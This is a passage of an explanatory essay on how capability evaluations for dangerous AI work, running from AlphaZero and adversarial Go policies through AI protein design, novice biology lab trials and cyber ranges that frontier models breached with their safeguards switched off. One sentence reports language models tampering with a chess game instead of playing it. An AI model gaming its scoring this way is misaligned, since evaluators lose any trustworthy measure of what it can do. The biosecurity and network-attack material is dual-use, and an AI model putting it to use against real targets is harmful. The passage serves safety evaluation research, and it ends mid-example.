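Many of the probes worked well. In a longer preprint from 2021, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an R² above 0.75. They also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation from the number of each kind of piece. As AlphaZero trained, the formula's piece values moved close to the conventional ones that beginners learn. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so at least part of what people know about chess probably follows from the rules.

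The overlap was incomplete. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, barely showed up, and much of what the network's later layers compute remained unexplained. The probes also show only that a concept can be predicted from the network's activity, and the network may not use the concept to choose moves.

AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. In recorded games from before 1800, players overwhelmingly opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and openings later became more varied. AlphaZero began with no preference and narrowed its choices during training. Different training runs settled on different replies to the same opening. For one position in the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, two runs gave about 90% probability to one defense, while two others gave more than 85% to another. Many players today consider the two defenses equally good.

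Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They searched for patterns of network activity that distinguished the lines AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and use it in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining patterns because these fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

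Four top grandmasters tested the remaining concepts. They included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later won the title. Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
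|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, did the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened the defenses around Black's king. In one continuation, this weakness made it worthwhile for White to trade a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six, and then simply continue developing the other pieces. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but the grandmaster had missed this use of it.

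Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and the players may have improved partly because they looked harder for strange moves in general. The researchers also kept only ideas that another program could learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They do suggest that some of AlphaZero's best ideas are hard for even the strongest players to find but easier to learn from examples.

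In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the differences. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that influence which moves they consider. They also tire, and in a winning position they often simplify the game to reduce the risk of a mistake. For AlphaZero, a quick win is worth no more than a slow one. It puts less weight on the value of the pieces and more on space and activity, and it switches readily from one side of the board to the other.

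### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Someone who cannot foresee any of these moves can still predict that AlphaZero will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, makes this point about Kasparov. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's likely moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, but he can still predict that Kasparov would beat the grandmaster. The prediction has content because a loss or a draw would count against it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn next, but still be confident about where it will end up.

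In both cases, the prediction depends on knowing what someone is trying to do and having reason to believe they are good at it. It doesn't require a list of steps, but the opponent also can't use it to work out which moves to prepare for. It is therefore more useful for judging how much danger there is than for designing defenses.

Chess ratings provide the evidence of skill. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score in a game depends only on *D*, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

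expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player rated 200 points above the opponent should average about 0.76 per game. Players gain points when they score more than expected and lose points when they score less. The calculation doesn't depend on how a player chooses moves, so it works equally well for a grandmaster, a tree search and a neural network.

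### What different tests would have found

Suppose an evaluator in 1979 had based a test for championship-level chess on how masters reason. The evaluator might have asked programs to explain a plan, or to pick out the few moves worth considering and justify them. Deep Blue would have failed badly. Davis, writing after Kasparov won his first match against the machine in 1996, observes that it had no concept of strategies or gambits and could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. He writes that it could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality".

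Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter making a similar point, that Deep Blue plays very good chess but we learn nothing from it about how people play. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies the human mind, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether a machine could beat the champion would have been wrong to treat a lack of humanlike understanding as a sign of weakness. AlphaZero might have earned partial credit if the evaluator could probe its network for human concepts, but its score would have given little idea of how well it played.

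Game results gave a much better picture of progress. According to the timeline in *Chess and Informatics*, programs first beat club players in the 1960s, and a program first reached a master's rating in 1981. In 1988, two programs beat grandmasters, nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. People who followed these results could see that programs were approaching the level of the best human players without knowing whether the programs understood anything.

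David Levy, a strong Scottish player, judged the programs this way. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that he saw no point in a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. He said he took up the challenge when CHESS 4.5 began doing well. He won the bet in 1978, beating that program's successor by 4.5 to 1.5, although the successor became the first program to win a game against a master.

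Levy's bet also shows the limits of such evidence. Results can show how strong programs are now, but forecasting when they will beat the champion requires an assumption about how fast they will improve, and Simon's assumption was badly wrong.

### The weaknesses of Go programs

A rating can also hide serious weaknesses, because it reflects only the opponents a player has faced. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won because they led KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well.

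The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

Davis had seen something similar in Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue. He thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. The following year, that was no longer enough to beat Deep Blue. The weakness in Go programs has been harder to remove.

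These weaknesses give defenders some hope, since a system that reaches a goal in an unfamiliar way may also fail in ways they can exploit. But the researchers had to train special opponents to find the flaw in KataGo, and defenders may not get the chance to practice against a dangerous system. KataGo is also still a strong player despite the flaw, and an evaluator who saw only the games it lost this way would seriously underestimate how well it plays against almost anyone else.

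### Where the analogy breaks down

Chess made it unusually easy for machines to find their own methods. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. AlphaZero could therefore practice entirely in simulation, training on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions (some may have appeared more than once). Laboratory biology can't be practiced this way, because experiments take time and materials and no simulator captures everything that might go wrong. Attacks on software are closer to chess, since an attacker can often practice on a copy of the target, but real networks change and their defenders may notice a failed attempt.

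Even among board games, a method that works on one may not work on another. *Learning to Play* notes that hand-built programs did well at chess and shogi, but nobody found rules of thumb good enough for Go, where programs had to learn from human games or from playing themselves. Deep Blue's success therefore didn't mean that fast search with a hand-built scoring function would soon master Go.

Chess also makes results easy to measure. Anyone can tell who won, and a program can play thousands of games without hurting anyone. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have to use proxy tasks, so outcome-based tests are harder to build. They also have to keep the scoring out of the model's reach, since some language models have tampered with a chess game instead of playing it.

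## Which expert steps has AI replaced in biology?

AI has taken over some steps in biology that used to need experts, even though it can't practice biology in simulation as AlphaZero practiced chess. The best-documented is working out a protein's shape, which used to take a laboratory months or years. A program can now often predict the shape accurately.

### Finding the shape of a protein

Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells. A cell builds each protein as a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. The sequence determines the shape, but Lupas, Pereira and colleagues note in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the relationship between the two eluded researchers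 for half a century.

Laboratories therefore measured shapes directly. In the traditional method, scientists grow a crystal from many copies of a protein, pass X-rays through it, and work out where the atoms are from the resulting pattern. This takes a lot of skill. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* lists the hurdles: producing enough of the protein, purifying it, finding conditions that suit it and collecting good data. Any of these steps can prove unworkable for a given protein. A newer method, cryo-electron microscopy, takes images of frozen molecules and doesn't need crystals. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, estimated that experimental work had produced structures for around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

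Other researchers tried to calculate the shape from physics, by computing the forces between the atoms and simulating how the chain folds. But even medium-sized proteins needed too much computation, and the available models of protein physics weren't accurate enough.

By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, a history of the field, researchers had begun using statistical shortcuts based on evolution. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation changes one, the protein may stop working unless the other changes too, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. Researchers could therefore compare related proteins from many species to guess which parts of the chain were in contact, without simulating any physics.

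### How AlphaFold predicts structures

DeepMind's AlphaFold uses the same evolutionary evidence but learns for itself how to interpret it. The 2020 version takes a protein's sequence, related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins. Its neural network keeps one table of the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. Some updates use simple geometry. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so what the network has inferred about two pairs limits the possibilities for the third.

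The second part of the network turns these tables into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point in space, then moves and rotates each one separately until they form a structure. The network then feeds its output back in as input several times to refine it.

Jumper and colleagues observed that AlphaFold's network often breaks the protein chain while predicting its structure. A real chain can't break and rejoin as it folds, but allowing breaks lets the program adjust every part of the structure at once. AlphaFold predicts the final structure without simulating the folding. A conventional physics calculation then makes small corrections to the structure, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate by the usual measure.

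AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from those that laboratories had solved and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Its developers also used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the network again on both sets. Unlike AlphaZero, which needed no human games, AlphaFold replaced an expert step by learning from decades of experts' laboratory results.

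The evidence that it worked comes from CASP, a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, and they submit predictions without seeing the answers. One way to score a prediction is to lay it over the measured structure as closely as possible and calculate the typical distance between matching points:

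RMSD = √[(1/*N*) Σ |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|²]

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the predicted and measured positions of a particular carbon atom in amino acid *i*, and *N* is the number of amino acids compared. Jumper and colleagues calculated this over 95% of each structure, so that a few badly placed amino acids would not dominate the score. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures.

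CASP could detect this advance because it scores only the outcome, as chess does. A test of whether AlphaFold could plan a crystallization or simulate a folding chain would have missed the advance.

### Designing new proteins

Protein design reverses the task of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. A scientist starts with a job the protein should do and needs a sequence that will produce such a protein. Designers used to modify natural proteins or build new ones through much expert judgment and trial and error. Generative AI tools now propose candidates. In one common approach, a model trained on known structures starts with random positions and gradually adjusts them into a plausible shape. A second model suggests sequences that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks whether they are likely to.

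In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, gives new antidotes to snake venom as an example of what AI protein design tools can do. A computer can propose proteins that should block a toxin, but someone still has to make them and test whether they do. A design may not fold as predicted, or may fold correctly and not work. Even one that works has to pass safety tests before a doctor can give it to a patient.

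AI has therefore replaced much of the expert work of proposing a molecule, but not the work of making and testing it. This is very useful to a laboratory that can already make and test molecules, and much less useful to someone who can't.

### A safeguard that relied on known sequences

The change in that one step was enough to weaken a safeguard. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders so that they don't supply the genetic instructions for something dangerous. Much of this screening checks for similarity to known sequences of concern, which made sense when nearly every dangerous protein anyone could make was natural or closely related to a natural one. Such screening has the same weakness as a capability evaluation that follows a planned route, because it checks for what people already know to be dangerous.

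In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues from Microsoft and partner organizations tested whether this assumption still held. They found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern, then developed software updates that greatly improved detection. Microsoft says the team spent ten months on the problem, working discreetly because of the risks, and distributed the fix to DNA synthesis companies worldwide. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

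The study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show that any of the redesigned proteins would have worked. But it shows that a screening tool can do well on every threat its designers know about and still have a serious gap. Testing the tools on more sequences found in nature would not have revealed this gap.

Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a choke point, because a protein designed on a computer remains a computer file until someone makes the DNA for it. Defenders could therefore improve the checks at that step without having to predict each design.

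### Does hands-on skill limit every route?

Many biosecurity specialists think that skilled laboratory work is a much larger obstacle of the same kind. If every route to a biological weapon requires it, a novice would still be unable to make one even if a model found a computational shortcut. In the earlier worked example, this would keep *r*, the chance that another route is open, low for anyone without laboratory skill.

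The skill in question is often called tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people can't fully put into writing. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, illustrates it with pipetting, the routine task of moving small amounts of liquid. Written instructions may tell a researcher to do this gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. (One reader who has worked with DNA called this a slight exaggeration and replied that basic coordination is enough for most of the work.)

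Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs at George Mason University, makes a broader case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and sent to other facilities for production. The production staff had extensive instructions and samples but couldn't make either weapon until the designers came to help. In one case production took five years, partly because the staff had to adapt the instructions to a new site.

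On her account, individuals hold only part of this knowledge. Some belongs to teams and disappears when they split up, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work. A chatbot that gives better instructions can't supply this team and organizational knowledge, and a user without training may not notice when the instructions are wrong. She also objects to assessments that consider only the first stage of a weapons program, because the later stages need different skills and a failure at any of them can ruin the effort. She would rather judge a new technology by its effect on the entire process.

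Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They think language models can put into words much of what a technical project needs to succeed, and that the leading models of 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, similarly warn against treating a lack of laboratory experience as a security strategy.

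Tacit knowledge may also have become less of a barrier before chatbots existed. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of it. Video, for example, lets a person watch a technique that would be hard to describe.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes about complete weapons programs, while Brent and McKelvey mainly ask whether a model can guide someone through technical work. A model might get a novice further in the laboratory than the skeptics expect and still leave them far from having a weapon. But the skeptics' argument is much less reassuring about people who already have the skills. A trained team with a working laboratory could use a new computational method immediately, and an evaluation of novices alone would not measure how much it helped them.

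### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until recently, almost all the evidence in this dispute came from history and written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory experiment so far, an uplift study run by the nonprofit Active Site. CSIS cited the study's main result as an example of how much the choice of task matters, but what can be concluded from that result depends on the details.

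The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

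Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose their own materials and methods, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Within each task, the trial scored outcomes rather than methods, but the researchers had taken the sequence of tasks from established practice.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner.

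The AI group also tended to get further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62. They did the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

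So few people finished that the main comparison gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

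The work in the trial was also easier than it would be in reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Other features may have made AI look less useful than it could be. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photograph. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

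The trial's results are also limited by their age. In a post published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial tested what novices could do with mid-2025 models on a fixed set of tasks, and the models available in late 2026 are considerably stronger.

### Was it their hands or the advice?

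The trial may be weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears. Participants had supposedly expert-level advice available and still failed at the bench, but a later study of their notebooks and conversations suggests that the advice often wasn't good.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Since only 12 of them completed the task, poor laboratory skill looked like the main problem.

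The notebooks show that many of the 56 people requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the incorrect ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of the 56 but 41% of these 29.

The 41% is an upper estimate of how often the hands-on part succeeds, because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench even with the right ones. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill mattered, but wrong advice accounted for some of the failures that people had attributed to a lack of skill. This matters for forecasts because better models can fix wrong advice. The analysis found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. It suggests that future trials could find a larger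 benefit.

### When written tests overestimate

In biology, tests based on human methods have sometimes overstated how much AI can help novices. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many people took scores like this as a sign that a novice with the model could do near-expert work.

Novices did improve a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices with and without access to AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Many of the models were the same as those in the laboratory trial, or from the same generation,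 yet that trial found no significant improvement in completing the core tasks.

The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast shows that using the first result to predict the second would be very misleading. The written tests correctly measured what the models knew, but it was a mistake to assume that a novice could turn that knowledge into laboratory work.

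Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons why the knowledge didn't carry over. Experts write the questions in such tests in precise technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer. Text is also a poor way to teach a physical technique, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem outside the laboratory, where the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. This suggests that the novices failed to use some of the models' abilities, and that an agent acting for them might use more.

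Experts made the same mistake when they predicted the trial's results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
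| Median forecast, everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, even about people working without AI. There were only 17 of them, so this may be partly chance, but experts may also forget how hard their work is for a beginner. That would be a problem for evaluation design, which depends on experts to say which steps stop most people.

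After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A reduction of that size seems about right for a single trial of older models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 meeting on AI and biology warned against assuming that impressive answers translate into real ability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

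### Planning experiments and running them

Getting from a good written answer to work at the bench takes a lot of scientific judgment, and AI has taken over only part of it. In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment in which GPT-5 improved a routine, harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of testing and introduced a new mechanism. The model contributed ideas, and laboratory experiments showed which ones worked.

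Agents are less reliable when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, then asked each to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

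This score could be too low because the criteria come from what the laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment would lose marks. Someone would have to run both experiments to find out whether the agent's choice was better.

Biological tests are slow and expensive and may give only partial results, which limits how fast AI can find new methods in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts the field with mathematics, where a program can generate many candidate solutions and check them at almost no cost. An AI system looking for an unusual route in biology therefore has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, unless it can find a reliable way to test ideas on a computer.

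Automation may loosen this limit. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, and they don't show that a novice could use it to do anything dangerous.

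But the person who requests an experiment there doesn't need the skill to carry it out. If such laboratories become common, every biological route will still include physical work, but that work will be less of a barrier to people who can't do it themselves. Their progress will depend more on who runs the laboratory and which requests it accepts.

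## How do cyber tests built on human attack steps perform?

An AI agent can carry out every step of an attack on a computer network in software, without a laboratory, so evaluators can build a practice network, tell a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. But people choose most of the steps in these tests and grade difficulty by how long the work would take a person.

### Single-skill challenges and cyber ranges

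A capture-the-flag challenge tests a single skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The model passes if it retrieves the hidden text, whatever method it uses. But designers draw on human practice when they decide which skills to test and how hard each challenge is.

Models have improved so quickly that many of these challenges no longer separate the best ones. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. More recently, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%. Both models scored much lower on evasion (avoiding detection),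 at 52% and 51%.

These challenges leave out combining skills. A real attack may involve dozens of steps on many machines, and a mistake at any step can end it. Cyber ranges test the whole sequence. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks with weaknesses arranged into "sequential attack chains". The designers decide where the weaknesses go, so they decide most of the attack route.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

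AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four connected sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected database. The designers laid out 32 steps and estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) notes that the range "contains an intentional attack path".

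No model had finished the range before Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. Others soon followed.

| Reported | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

By July, four publicly released models with private weights had finished the test, and CAISI reports success rates of 6 and 7 out of 10 for the best of them. Kimi K3 matters despite its lower score because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it.

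AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. When models must complete a range's steps in order, an early obstacle can keep them from reaching the later steps, so a failure may be weak evidence about the skill the range was meant to test.

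Both ranges are also easier than most real targets because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges that appeared in June, suggests that these differences matter. The AI systems it tested completed a substantial share of the attack tasks, but they often missed hidden openings, triggered decoys and left warning signs for defenders. Their results also varied between runs.

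### What a count of steps can show

AISI publishes the average number of steps each model completes and the number of attempts that finish. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never finished but completed 16 steps on average.

An average can hide large differences between attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. If its three successful attempts counted as 32 steps each, the other seven averaged just under 18, which isn't much better than Opus 4.6. An attacker who can run the model ten times may care more about the three successes than about the average.

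A bigger problem arises if a model leaves the planned route. Here are three invented runs on a range with 32 steps:

| Run | Steps completed | Furthest step reached | Reached the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follows the route to step 24 and gets stuck | 24 | 24 | No |
| B completes steps 1–6, finds a way straight to step 27 and finishes | 12 | 32 | Yes |
| C completes steps 1–6, takes an unlisted route and runs out of time one action before the goal | 6 | 6 | No |

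Counting completed steps gives run A twice the score of run B, although only B succeeded. Scoring each run by the furthest step it reached corrects this, as does giving a model credit for the steps it skipped to get there. Neither correction helps with run C, which almost succeeded but looks like an early failure.

A model that took the listed steps in a different order would cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose it completed only steps 1–6 and 15–20. It would score 12 if the test counted completed steps, but 20 if the test used the furthest step reached. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives the average step that the model "reached" (17), while AISI's earlier results give the average number "completed". These two measures are equivalent only if the model follows the sequence.

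Agents sometimes skip work that a test expects. In RAND's study of agents and novices, one AI model used the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. A scorer who counts steps would have to decide whether to give that model credit for the work it skipped.

Coarser scoring makes the exact steps less important. When evaluators group the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones, a model can choose its own route between them, but it must still reach them to earn credit. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* allows more variation by organizing its scenarios as attack trees, the branching diagrams that Schneier used for the safe, but the designers still had to think of each branch.

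Irregular argues that single-task tests underestimate risk because they hide how often models fail to combine tasks. But those failures seem to suggest that the tests overestimate risk. If a model can do each task but not the sequence, testing the tasks separately will make it look more dangerous than it is. Scenario tests are still better evidence, though they may either raise or lower an estimate of a model's ability.

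A cyber range can detect a complete attack by any route if the scorer checks whether the model reached the goal. Step counts are most likely to mislead when a model doesn't finish the attack, and those are the results a developer might use to argue that a model is safe. A simulated network also contains few weaknesses other than those its designers put there, so a model that is good at finding unusual routes may have none to find.

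### A range with no planned route

AISI removed the planted attack route from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run by "identifying attack paths that we did not intentionally place".

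*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

The models received a goal and control of the research part of the network, but no instructions for reaching the goal. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

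AISI had not expected such a quick result. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as saying that the models solved it "the first time we used it". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a solution until the following year. (The five months are not a measure of how long a human attacker would need.)

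The result depends on several conditions that favored the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to the attacks. Zorz adds that AISI had to disable a Windows protection and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

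That error is a small example of the problem with planned routes. AISI's designers intended attackers to begin outside, but accidentally left a way around that stage. On a range that scored the outer stage separately, the models might have lost points for skipping it. On Zero Energy they still had to reach the goal, so the error made the test easier but didn't make the result meaningless.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because Zero Energy lacked some protections. Together, the results don't show that the model could break into any well-defended company.

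GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were six percentage points apart on Irregular's single-skill network challenges, but on Zero Energy, one succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. The tests differ in many ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the single-skill scores alone gave little reason to expect such a large difference.

Zero Energy also tests an ability that some safety policies name. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" cyber level by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies end to end, given only a high-level goal. A test that supplies the strategy can't measure this ability. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level and that AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating.

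### How a time horizon works

Cyber ranges are expensive to build, and AISI had only two when it published its estimates of the rate of progress in May 2026. It based those estimates on its large set of single-skill challenges instead, using time horizons. The calculation starts with tasks of many lengths, measured by how long each would take a human expert. A model attempts them all, and evaluators fit a curve to its successes and failures. One common form of the curve is:

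chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the expert time for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this approach to five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take a person seconds to challenges that take many hours. The range has to be wide because it is hard to fit the curve reliably using only tasks that a model always solves or only tasks that it always fails.

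Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of each of four lengths, with these results:

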